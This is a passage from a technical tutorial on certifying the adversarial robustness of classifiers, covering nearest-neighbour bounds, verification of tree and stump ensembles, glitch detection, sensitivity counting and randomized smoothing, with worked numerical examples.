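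There is also a bound that requires no optimisation. For each $b$, take the largest distance from $x$ to a bisector between $b$ and some $a$, and then take the smallest of these values over all $b$:

$$\min_b\,\max_a\ \frac{\|x-b\|_2^2-\|x-a\|_2^2}{2\,\|b-a\|_2}\ \le\ r^*(x).$$

Unlike trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers also have a continuous score, which is the gap between the input's distances to the nearest training point of each of the two classes. Each distance changes by at most the distance the input moves, so the gap has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and half the gap is a certified radius. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves this bound from the triangle inequality and shows that the bisector bound is never worse. For training points $a = (0,0)$ and $b = (1,0)$ from different classes and the input $x = (0,1)$, half the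 gap is $(\sqrt2-1)/2 \approx 0.207$, while the bisector bound gives the exact radius of 0.5.

Voting among $k$ neighbours makes the exact calculation much slower. With 1,000 training points and $k = 3$, there are up to 166 million cells. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) shows that under Euclidean distance the calculation takes polynomial time for any fixed $k$, but the exponent has to grow with $k$ unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

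Even a classifier with few cells can be hard to certify. If it measures closeness in $\ell_1$, its cells need not be convex. Voráček and Hein prove that computing the radius for $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations is then NP-hard, even with one training point per class. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the radius can still be computed in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues prove a similar hardness result for binary features when distance, for both the classifier and the perturbation, is the number of differing features. They still used general-purpose solvers to solve instances with hundreds of features and thousands of training points in under two minutes. In one of their examples, changing 13 of 784 black-and-white pixels turns a 4 into a 9.

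### Quantized networks

In a network with step activations, each first-layer unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. The later layers receive only this pattern of zeros and ones, so the network's output is constant on each cell, the set of inputs that share a pattern. With 100 first-layer units and at least as many features, there can be $2^{100}$ cells, or about $10^{30}$. A linear or quadratic program can still compute the distance to any one cell, but there are too many cells to check them all.

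Quantized networks, which use rounded numbers, pose the same difficulty. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying them is PSPACE-hard, which would make it at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, explain that this result concerns properties stated in terms of individual bits, for networks whose number format is a separate part of the problem. Robustness within an $\ell_\infty$ distance needs only linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, and they prove that finding a violation is then NP-complete, as it is for networks with exact arithmetic.

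Practical tools therefore search the cells implicitly, with integer programming or logic solvers. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) reports verifying networks more than twice as large as earlier methods could handle. A single tree doesn't need this implicit search because it stores every cell as a leaf, so it never has more cells than nodes. A sum of $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each can have up to $L^T$ cells while storing only $TL$ leaves.

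## Certifying ensembles of stumps and trees

We can find the exact radius of a single tree by comparing the input with every leaf. An ensemble of $T$ trees with $n$ leaves each has $n^T$ combinations of leaves, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for a hundred trees with eight leaves each. Many of these combinations are impossible because their boxes have no point in common. Ten stumps on the same feature, for example, have 1,024 combinations, of which at most 11 are possible. A verifier has to check whether any possible combination within the allowed perturbation of the input changes the class.

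Consider a vote of three stumps. One outputs $+1$ if $x_1 \ge 0.5$, another if $x_2 \ge 0.4$ and the last if $x_1 \ge 0.3$. Otherwise they output $-1$. At $(0.7, 0.6)$ all three output $+1$, and the class changes once two of them output $-1$. There are two minimal ways to achieve this:

| Change | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $x_1$ past 0.5 and $x_2$ past 0.4 | **0.2** | **0.283** | **0.4** | 2 |
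| Lower $x_1$ past 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | **1** |

The robustness radius is 0.2 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.283 in $\ell_2$ and 0.4 in $\ell_1$, and changing a single feature can change the class. The nearest threshold is 0.2 away in all three norms, but crossing only that threshold leaves a two-to-one majority for the original class.

### Why the general problem is hard

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble has a counterexample to robustness near a given input is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the ensemble on it, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case.

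The proof translates a logic problem, 3-SAT, into an ensemble. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a given set, where a clause looks like "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true above 0.5. Each of the $m$ clauses becomes a tree that tests its three variables. Exactly one path through this tree makes the clause false, and it ends in a leaf with the value $-m$. All other leaves have the value $+1$. An input that satisfies every clause therefore scores $m$, and one that violates any clause scores at most $(m-1) - m = -1$. So the ensemble has a positive score for some input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

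This argument doesn't involve distance. Deciding whether any input gets the positive class is already hard, so choosing another norm doesn't help. The proof uses trees of depth 3, but Wang and colleagues, who extended the exact single-tree algorithm to norms other than $\ell_\infty$, note that the problem is NP-complete for trees of depth 2 or more. Stumps are the exception, because the difficulty of certifying an ensemble of them depends on the norm.

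### An exact integer program

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the ensembles people train may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore write the search for the nearest counterexample as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Commercial solvers handle many such programs well.

For the three stumps, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 if $x_1 < 0.5$, $x_1 < 0.3$ and $x_2 < 0.4$ respectively, and 0 otherwise. A value below 0.3 is also below 0.5, which gives the constraint $b \le a$. The class changes if

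$$3 - 2(a+b+c) \le 0 .$$

The distance from $(0.7, 0.6)$ is also linear in these variables. The $\ell_1$ distance is $0.2a + 0.2b + 0.2c$, because $x_1$ must fall by 0.2 to cross the threshold at 0.5 and by another 0.2 to cross the one at 0.3. The squared $\ell_2$ distance is $0.04a + 0.12b + 0.04c$. For $\ell_\infty$, the program minimises an extra variable $z$ that must be at least $0.2a+0.2b$ and at least $0.2c$. Solving the three programs gives the radii in the table.

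Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, which equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. At a node whose test has the variable $p$, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to at most $p$, and those on the "false" side to at most $1-p$. Once the test variables are fixed at 0 or 1, these constraints force every leaf variable to 0 except the one for the leaf that the input reaches. The solver therefore never has to branch on the leaf variables, and the program grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

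Further constraints can exclude impossible inputs. If a categorical variable has $K$ categories with one feature each, exactly $K-1$ of those features must be below 0.5, which is one linear equation. Solvers work with a numerical tolerance, so Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001 to some of the distances to place a point strictly on the other side of a threshold. This is harmless on most data, but Chen and colleagues found an average radius of only 0.00076 on web spam.

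Kantchelian and colleagues tested the program on the task of distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s. For 100 test images, they used the Gurobi solver to find the nearest counterexamples for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a forest of 80 much deeper trees. Both ensembles were among the most accurate models in the comparison but were the easiest to fool in every norm. A third ensemble, trained on adversarial examples, also had 1,000 trees, but of depth 6. The solver had still not finished with this ensemble after a day on a six-core machine. The two extra levels of depth surely contributed to the difficulty, but size alone doesn't determine it.

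Letting the 0/1 variables take fractional values can save time. This relaxation enlarges the set of candidates, so its minimum is still a valid certified radius. For the three stumps in $\ell_\infty$, it sets $a = c = 0.75$ and $b = 0$, which certifies 0.15 instead of 0.2. The loss is much larger on real ensembles. Chen and colleagues ran the relaxation on boosted ensembles for nine datasets, and it certified on average between 13 and 31 percent of the exact radius. It took at least two fifths as long as the exact program, which is too little time saved to justify such weak certificates.

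### Stumps in the maximum norm

An ensemble of stumps has a structure that the general program ignores. Each stump depends on one feature, so we can group the stumps by feature and write the score as a sum of one-dimensional step functions, $F(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. Under $\ell_\infty$ every feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of what the others do. The lowest score within reach is therefore the sum of the lowest values for each feature:

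$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} F(x+\delta) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} g_k(x_k+\delta_k).$$

Andriushchenko and Hein use this identity to check robustness exactly. For each feature, they sort the thresholds and compute the value of $g_k$ on every interval that a perturbation can reach. Sorting takes the most time, so the check takes $O(T \log T)$ steps for $T$ stumps.

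In the example, $g_1$ equals 2 from 0.5 up, 0 between 0.3 and 0.5, and $-2$ below 0.3, while $g_2$ equals 1 from 0.4 up and $-1$ below:

| $\varepsilon$ | Lowest $g_1$ | Lowest $g_2$ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 0 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| above 0.4 | $-2$ | $-1$ | $-3$ |

The score becomes negative as soon as $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.2, which is the exact radius. The lowest score can change only when $\varepsilon$ passes the distance to some threshold. There are at most $T$ such distances, so checking them in increasing order finds the radius without a binary search.

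Unlike the local Lipschitz certificate, this one doesn't stop at the nearest threshold, since crossing a few small jumps may leave the sum positive.

### When features share a budget

In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, moving one feature leaves less room to move the others. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in $\ell_1$, either feature of the example can cross its nearest threshold, but not both at once. Adding the features' separate minima would give a score of $-1$, although the class is stable up to $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

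Choosing which thresholds to cross with a limited budget is the knapsack problem, in which one packs items of given weights and values into a bag of limited capacity. Wang and colleagues turn this resemblance into a proof that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for every finite $p > 0$. Suppose the items have weights $w_i$ and whole-number values $v_i$, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most $C$ and is worth at least $D$. Give each item its own feature, start the input at zero, and let the stump for item $i$ lower the score by $v_i$ once $x_i$ reaches $w_i^{1/p}$. Let the score start at $D - \tfrac12$ and set $\varepsilon = C^{1/p}$. Crossing the thresholds of a selection $S$ is possible exactly when

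$$\sum_{i\in S} \bigl(w_i^{1/p}\bigr)^p = \sum_{i \in S} w_i \;\le\; \varepsilon^p = C ,$$

and it makes the score negative exactly when the values add up to at least $D$. (The published proof starts the score at $D$, which leaves a tie at zero. Starting half a point lower avoids it.)

Under $\ell_0$, by contrast, the problem is easy because every changed feature counts equally, however large the change. If an attacker may change $k$ features, the worst choice is the $k$ features that can lower the score the most, and sorting finds them in $O(T + d\log d)$ time. Wang and colleagues applied this test, which is exact, to ensembles of 20 stumps that they had trained for robustness under $\ell_\infty$. Their results show that robustness against small changes to all features doesn't guarantee robustness against a large change to one. On breast-cancer data, 95.62 percent of the test inputs were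 either misclassified already or could be after a change to one feature. The figure was 100 percent on diabetes data, but only 4.50 percent on the task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 5.

Knapsack problems are hard mainly when the numbers need high precision, and this suggests a bound for the other norms. In $\ell_1$, Wang and colleagues divide the budget into steps of size $\nu$ and process the features one at a time. Let $\tilde D(a, j)$ be a lower bound on the contribution of the first $j$ features when they share $a$ steps, and let $C(b, j)$ be the lowest value of $g_j$ when feature $j$ moves by less than $b$ steps. Then

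$$\tilde D(a, j+1) \;=\; \min_{1\le b\le a}\ \bigl[\tilde D(a-b+1,\, j) + C(b,\, j+1)\bigr].$$

When a feature uses $b$ steps, the method counts only $b-1$ of them, so it undercounts each feature's change by up to one step. The bound therefore allows slightly larger changes than the attacker can make, which makes the method sound but incomplete. Smaller steps reduce the error but increase the running time. For other finite $p$, one can divide $\varepsilon^p$ in the same way, because the $p$-th powers of the changes add up.

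The loss was small in practice. Wang and colleagues compared the bound with the exact integer program on five datasets, again with 20 stumps and in $\ell_1$. The share of inputs that the model misclassified or the method failed to certify was identical on two datasets and at most 0.1 percentage points higher with the bound on the other three. The bound was 40 to 120 times faster to compute. But twenty stumps use at most twenty features, so few features could get a free step. An ensemble that uses hundreds of features would need a finer grid for the same accuracy.

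### Bounding each tree separately

A tree usually tests several features, so the score no longer splits into one function per feature. Andriushchenko and Hein split it by tree instead. For an input with a positive score, they find the lowest leaf value that each tree can return within distance $\varepsilon$, and add these values:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} f_t(x+\delta).$$

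If the right side is positive, the prediction is robust. Computing the right side requires only one pass through the leaves of each tree, and the method works in any norm.

The bound is loose when the worst leaves of different trees lie in different directions. Take a score on one feature with a constant term of 0.5, a stump that outputs $+1$ from 0.5 up and $-1$ below, and a stump that outputs $+1$ below 0.9 and $-1$ from there up. At $x = 0.7$ the score is $0.5+1+1 = 2.5$. Below 0.5, or from 0.9 up, one stump outputs $-1$ and the other $+1$, so the score is 0.5. It is positive everywhere and the robustness radius is infinite. Yet for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.2, each stump can reach its lower value somewhere in the interval, and the bound becomes

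$$0.5 - 1 - 1 = -1.5 .$$

Bounding each stump separately certifies no radius beyond 0.2, because it adds one stump's output for an input below 0.5 to another's output for an input at 0.9 or above, and no single input can produce both. Grouping the stumps by feature would solve this problem. With deeper trees, the verifier has to check which combinations of leaves a single input can reach.

### Boxes that meet in pairs

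Chen and colleagues turn this check into a graph problem for $\ell_\infty$. Each node is a leaf whose box comes within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. An edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. Picking one leaf from every tree so that all the boxes overlap then means finding a clique, a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge.

Each edge compares only two boxes, but a clique always corresponds to an actual input because boxes with sides parallel to the axes share a common point whenever every pair overlaps. This isn't true of all shapes, since the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs without sharing a point. On a single feature, each box is an interval $(l_i, r_i]$. The interval with the largest left end overlaps the one with the smallest right end, so the largest left end lies below the smallest right end, and points just above that left end belong to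 all the intervals. Applying the same argument to each feature gives a point that lies in every box. The $\ell_\infty$ ball around the input is also a box, so the common point can lie within $\varepsilon$ of the input as well.

The prediction is therefore robust exactly when no clique with one leaf from each tree has leaf values whose sum changes the class. For more than two classes, Chen and colleagues compare the predicted class with one other class at a time. For each comparison, they put the trees of both classes in one graph and negate the leaf values of one class. They then take the smallest radius across all comparisons.

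In other norms the ball isn't a box, and the argument fails. The three stumps provide a counterexample in $\ell_1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The regions $x_1 < 0.5$ and $x_2 < 0.4$ overlap, and each is 0.2 away from $(0.7, 0.6)$, but their intersection is 0.4 away, outside the ball. Wang and colleagues correct for this by computing the distance from the input to the intersection, which takes one subtraction per feature.

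The graph also shows when exact verification is feasible. Chen and colleagues prove that it takes at most

$$\min\bigl\{O(n^T),\ O\bigl((2Tn)^d\bigr)\bigr\}$$

time for $T$ trees with up to $n$ leaves each and $d$ features. The second expression is polynomial if $d$ is fixed. A hundred trees with eight leaves have 700 thresholds, and if these are split evenly between two features, they cut the plane into at most $351^2 = 123{,}201$ cells. A computer can check all of those in a moment. With 784 pixels, neither expression offers any comfort.

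### Merging trees in groups

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues stop partway. They divide the trees into small groups and list every combination of overlapping leaves within each group. Each combination becomes a new node whose box is the intersection of the leaves' boxes and whose value is the sum of their values. Adding the worst node value from each group gives a bound that accounts for conflicts within groups but not between them.

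In the example with the constant 0.5, putting the two stumps into one group is enough to certify every radius. No input is both below 0.5 and at least 0.9, so the combination $-1-1$ never appears in the list. The worst remaining sum is $-1+1 = 0$, so the bound on the score is 0.5.

The new nodes are also boxes, so the method can merge groups of groups and tighten the bound at each level. The bound is exact once all the trees are in one group. Getting there may take exponential time, but every earlier level gives a valid certificate, so one can stop when time runs out.

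Chen and colleagues merged two to four trees at a time and compared the result with the exact integer program on ordinary boosted ensembles. Three of their datasets show the range of results, with radii in $\ell_\infty$ and times per input:

| Dataset | Certified radius | Exact radius | Ratio | Time for the bound | Time for the exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS (simulated particle collisions) | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 1.3 s | 68 min |
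| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.00 | 5.1 s | 367 s |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.66 | 0.4 s | 47 s |

On HIGGS the bound was more than 3,000 times faster than the exact program and still certified about four fifths of the exact radius. The ratios for HIGGS and MNIST need some caution because the certified radii are averages over 500 inputs, but the exact program was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50. The web-spam averages both cover 500 inputs, and the bound was loosest there. On a smaller, 20-tree model for diabetes data, the bound approached the exact radius as Chen and colleagues merged more levels.

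Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in $\ell_1$ with ensembles of 20 trees. Their version certified every robust input on four of five datasets, and on the fifth it missed robust inputs making up 0.2 percent of the total. It was only two to eight times faster than the exact program, which took less than a tenth of a second per input on models of this size.

### Other verifiers and how far they scale

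Abstract interpretation is a general technique for running a program on a whole set of inputs at once. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, give a simple version that sends a box of inputs through each tree. At each node, the box goes left or right if it lies entirely on that side of the threshold, and both ways if the threshold cuts it. The leaves it reaches contain every class the tree could return for an input in the box. For a majority vote, the ensemble's class is certain if more than half of the trees can return only that class.

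This rule treats the trees separately, so it has the same weakness as the per-tree bound. Splitting an undecided box into smaller ones can remove the weakness but leaves more boxes to check. Wang and colleagues mention a verifier by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani that refines its partition of the input space in this way, and verifiers by Ranzato and Zanella that use abstract interpretation.

Another approach is to write the problem as a logical formula with inequalities and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas have a solution. The formulas for trees are easy to write but hard to solve. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the SMT solver Z3 with Gurobi on 15 ensembles, searching each feature for a kind of erratic behaviour. On a diabetes model, Gurobi took 0.8 seconds per feature on average and Z3 took 1,149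 seconds. On ten of the ensembles, Z3 didn't finish a single feature within 5,000 seconds.

With Gurobi, Chandra and colleagues report solving most cases within about an hour and a half for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features. That is a respectable size for a boosted model, but their problem isn't the same as computing a radius around a given input, so the times aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) does measure robustness at a fixed $\varepsilon$. Verification times on its test sets ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests. The models also differed in depth and number of trees, however, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from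 boosting itself. Faster solvers have extended the range of exact verification, but they haven't removed the exponential growth. (Training can also produce ensembles that are easier to verify.)

### Stability beyond the test set

A certificate for one input doesn't cover the next applicant, whose data may be slightly different. The clique method can cover some larger sets because it works with any box in place of the ball around the input. Chen and colleagues used this to find pixels in a digit image that can take any brightness without changing the class, as long as the other pixels stay fixed. The box can't be the whole input space, since a classifier that uses both classes has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary.

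Calzavara and colleagues propose a measure between these extremes. They point out that verified accuracy depends on which inputs are in the test set. In their example, a classifier could be robust on 70 percent of one test set but only 40 percent of another whose inputs are slightly shifted. They call a classifier resilient at $x$ if it is robust there and its predictions are stable under attack at every neighbour of $x$ that could have been sampled instead.

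When the attack and the neighbourhood are balls in the same norm, with radii $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, resilience reduces to ordinary robustness at radius $\varepsilon + \eta$. If the classifier is resilient at $x$, every point within $\eta$ of $x$ keeps its class under changes of up to $\varepsilon$. The class therefore doesn't change along the straight line from $x$ to any such point, or under a further step of up to $\varepsilon$, so it is constant within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of $x$. Conversely, if the class is constant there, the classifier is stable at every point within $\eta$ of $x$. Any verifier for a single input can therefore check resilience, provided the prediction at $x$ is correct.

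The method of Calzavara and colleagues is more general, since the set of perturbations available to the attacker need not be a ball. It analyses the ensemble without any test data and computes part of the region in which predictions are stable. Computing the whole region would again require considering exponentially many combinations of leaves. A classifier is resilient at $x$ if it is robust there and the neighbourhood of $x$ lies inside the computed part.

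The same region gives a way to avoid the problem at the decision boundary. If the classifier abstains on every input outside the region, a permitted attack on an input it answers can make it abstain but cannot make it give a different answer. How useful this is depends on how many real inputs fall inside the region.

### Glitches

Some sensitivity near a threshold is intended. If a university admits students above a certain grade, two almost equal grades will sometimes lead to different decisions. Chandra and colleagues look for something harder to justify, such as a model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They call this a glitch. Formally, it consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ in one feature only, in increasing order, where the score at $x$ is higher than at both others or lower than at both. Its magnitude is

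$$\frac{\min\bigl\{|F(x)-F(x^-)|,\ |F(x)-F(x^+)|\bigr\}}{|x^+ - x^-|},$$

where the denominator is the distance along that feature.

If the score has a Lipschitz constant $L$, every glitch has magnitude at most $L/2$, because the two changes in score add up to at most $L\,|x^+-x^-|$ and the smaller one is at most half of that. This gives no bound for trees, but their glitches still have finite magnitude because a glitch must cross two different thresholds on the same feature, and the distance between them is positive. A single stump has an infinite Lipschitz constant but no glitches, because its score only rises or only falls.

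Both thresholds can belong to the same tree, because one tree can test a feature twice, so Chandra and colleagues are not quite right to state that they must belong to different trees. For example, if a tree returns $-1$ up to 0.5, $+1$ from there to 0.95, and $-1$ beyond, its largest glitch has magnitude $2/0.45 \approx 4.4$.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The proof again encodes the clauses of a logic puzzle as trees, and adds a control feature that produces a large enough oscillation only if all clauses can be true together. To search for glitches in practice, Chandra and colleagues extended the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to three unknown inputs. They found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and then rose again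 within a tiny range of one measure of cell deformity, and three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. On five of the 15 models, the search for the largest glitch reached the time limit, so the solver returned the largest it had found without proving that no larger one exists.

They also argue that ordinary robustness checks raise too many alarms. To test this, they called a robustness violation anticipated if the training data near it included both classes. On a diabetes model, 389 of 392 violations were anticipated, which supports their argument. The web spam results don't support it, since all 333 violations in a robustly trained model were unanticipated. Yet the local search found no glitches in that model, so a model without glitches can still be easy to attack.

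### Counting sensitive regions

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts violations in a tree ensemble. The user chooses some sensitive features, such as age or gender. A region of the input space is sensitive if changing only those features, and crossing at most $d$ thresholds, can change the score by more than a chosen gap $G$. Earlier tools checked only whether at least one pair of inputs with this property exists. That check is already NP-hard, and most large ensembles have such a pair.

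A small example from Naik and colleagues has two trees with two thresholds on each of two features, so there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ regions. One feature is sensitive, $d$ is 1 and the gap is 80. Two neighbouring regions have scores of $-15$ and 70, which differ by 85. No other pair differs by enough to meet the gap, so the count is 2 of the 9 regions.

The tool, XCount, splits the problem by the values of the sensitive features. For each pair of values that differ by at most $d$ thresholds, it builds a compact diagram of all settings of the other features for which the gap exceeds $G$. The same region can occur in several pairs, so adding the counts would count some regions more than once. XCount instead keeps a random sample of regions. Before adding regions from a new pair, it removes from the sample any that the new pair also contains. Each region then has the same chance of being in the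 final sample, so dividing the sample's size by the sampling rate estimates the total number of regions.

With the settings that Naik and colleagues used, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 10 percent of the true count with a probability of at least 90 percent. They imagine a regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 percent of the input space. An estimate of 0.9 percent would just meet this limit, since the true share is at most $0.9/0.9 = 1$ percent if the estimate is within 10 percent of it.

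XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. The problems used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. A leading exact counter solved 721, an approximate counter solved 579, and a version that builds one diagram for the whole ensemble solved 153. XCount left more than half of the problems unsolved even though the ensembles were moderate in size, so counting is considerably harder than finding one example.

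The count also gives every region the same weight. Suppose a lender's model has income thresholds at 10,000, 20,000, 20,010 and 20,020 euros, and only the two regions between the last three thresholds are sensitive. Those two are 40 percent of the five regions, but they cover just 20 euros of income and may contain no applicants. In another model, a single sensitive region may contain most of the applicants. To measure how many people are affected, a regulator would have to weight each region by the number of applicants in it.

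## Making a tree Lipschitz by smoothing it or changing the metric

The verifiers for tree ensembles leave the model unchanged and search its cells for one with a different class. One can instead make the score's Lipschitz constant $L$ finite, either by changing the model or by keeping its jumps and measuring distance differently. Dividing a margin by $L$ then gives a valid certificate, but it covers the changed model in the first case and uses the new distance in the second.

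### Averaging over noise

Let $h$ be a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, such as a tree or a vote of trees. Replace its output at $x$ by an average over Gaussian noise:

$$h_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x+\sigma z)\bigr],$$

where the components of $z$ are independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The average is the probability that $h$ returns 1 on a noisy copy of $x$. Near a threshold, some copies land on one side and some on the other, and their shares change gradually as $x$ moves.

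To bound the slope, write the average as an integral:

$$h_\sigma(x) = \int h(y)\,\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\,e^{-\|y-x\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,dy .$$

Here $x$ appears only in the noise density, which is smooth, so we can differentiate even though $h$ jumps. In the direction of a unit vector $u$, the slope is

$$u\cdot\nabla h_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x+\sigma z)\,(u\cdot z)\bigr].$$

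The number $u\cdot z$ is itself standard normal. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is largest if $h$ equals 1 exactly where $u\cdot z$ is positive. Hence

$$\|\nabla h_\sigma(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\int_0^\infty t\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

The smoothed function's Lipschitz constant in $\ell_2$ is at most about $0.4/\sigma$, however many jumps $h$ has. The smoothed classifier returns the more likely class. If that class has probability $p$, the margin is $p-\tfrac12$ and the certified radius is $\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,(p-\tfrac12)$.

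### A sharper radius

This radius is never more than $1.25\sigma$, even when $p$ is almost 1. The derivation allows the steepest slope everywhere, but the classifier that attains this slope returns 1 exactly where $u\cdot z>0$, and so has $p=\tfrac12$. If we know $p$, the worst case is a classifier that returns 1 where $u\cdot z > -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and the slope is then at most $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.

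Now take $\Phi^{-1}(h_\sigma(x))$ as the score. By the chain rule, its slope is the slope of $h_\sigma$ divided by $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(h_\sigma))$, which is at most $1/\sigma$. The score is zero where the two classes are equally likely, so the usual certificate gives the radius

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this result with a different argument and showed that it is tight. No larger radius can follow from $p$ alone, because for any perturbation longer than this radius, some linear classifier has the same $p$ at $x$ but changes class. With more than two classes, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes.

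A single stump shows how much the change of score matters. If the stump returns 1 from the threshold $b$ up and $x$ lies above $b$, then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-b}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = x-b ,$$

which is the exact distance to the threshold for every $\sigma$. With $x-b=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.25$, the simpler formula certifies only 0.181. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $h_\sigma$ approaches a step just as the tanh scores did, but $\Phi^{-1}$ undoes the flattening and the certificate stays exact. Smoothing also leaves a lone stump's decisions unchanged, and Cohen and colleagues prove the same for every linear classifier.

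### A certificate for a different model

A vote of several stumps does change. Take the three stumps that vote $+1$ if $x_1\ge0.5$, if $x_2\ge0.4$ and if $x_1\ge0.3$, with the input $(0.7, 0.6)$ and $\sigma=0.25$. A noisy copy gets a positive majority if its first feature is at least 0.5, or if that feature lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second is at least 0.4:

$$p = \Phi(0.8) + \bigl[\Phi(1.6)-\Phi(0.8)\bigr]\,\Phi(0.8) = 0.788 + 0.157\times0.788 \approx 0.912 .$$

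The smoothed vote's certified radius is $0.25\times1.353\approx0.338$, which is larger than the original vote's $\ell_2$ radius of 0.283. Both are correct because they apply to different classifiers. At $(0.49, 0.39)$, which is 0.297 away, the original vote returns $-1$ by two to one, but the smoothed vote still returns $+1$, with a probability of 0.626.

The result depends on the noise level:

| $\sigma$ | $p$ | $\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,(p-\tfrac12)$ | $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ |
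|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999999999 | 0.063 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.125 | 0.326 |
| 0.25 | 0.912 | 0.258 | 0.338 |
| 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.309 | 0.314 |

As the noise goes to zero, the last column falls to 0.283, the radius of the original vote. The certificate is only a lower bound on the smoothed vote's robustness radius, which is about 0.347 at $\sigma=0.25$.

Smoothing doesn't always increase the radius. The two-feature tree from the exact algorithm example has an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 at the same input. With $\sigma=0.25$, its smoothed version has $p\approx0.796$ and a certified radius of only 0.207.

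Noise can also erase a class. Suppose a class occupies a single band of width $w$ on one feature. At the centre of the band, a noisy copy stays inside with probability $2\Phi(w/2\sigma)-1$, which exceeds one half only if $w$ is greater than about $1.35\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed classifier never returns a class whose band is narrower than 0.34, even if the original tree classified it correctly. When Cohen and colleagues smoothed neural networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 67 percent at $\sigma=0.25$ to 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1.

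Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier. If a lender certifies the smoothed classifier but makes decisions with the original classifier, the certificate doesn't cover those decisions.

### Sampling, and why stumps don't need it

The derivation requires only that $h$ output 0 or 1, so it covers trees, forests and neural networks. The difficulty is computing $p$, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network. Instead, one draws noisy copies of the input, counts how often each class is predicted, and computes a lower bound on $p$ that holds with high confidence. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives 100,000 copies per input and 99.9 percent confidence as typical. The resulting certificate is probabilistic, and the procedure abstains if the counts are too close.

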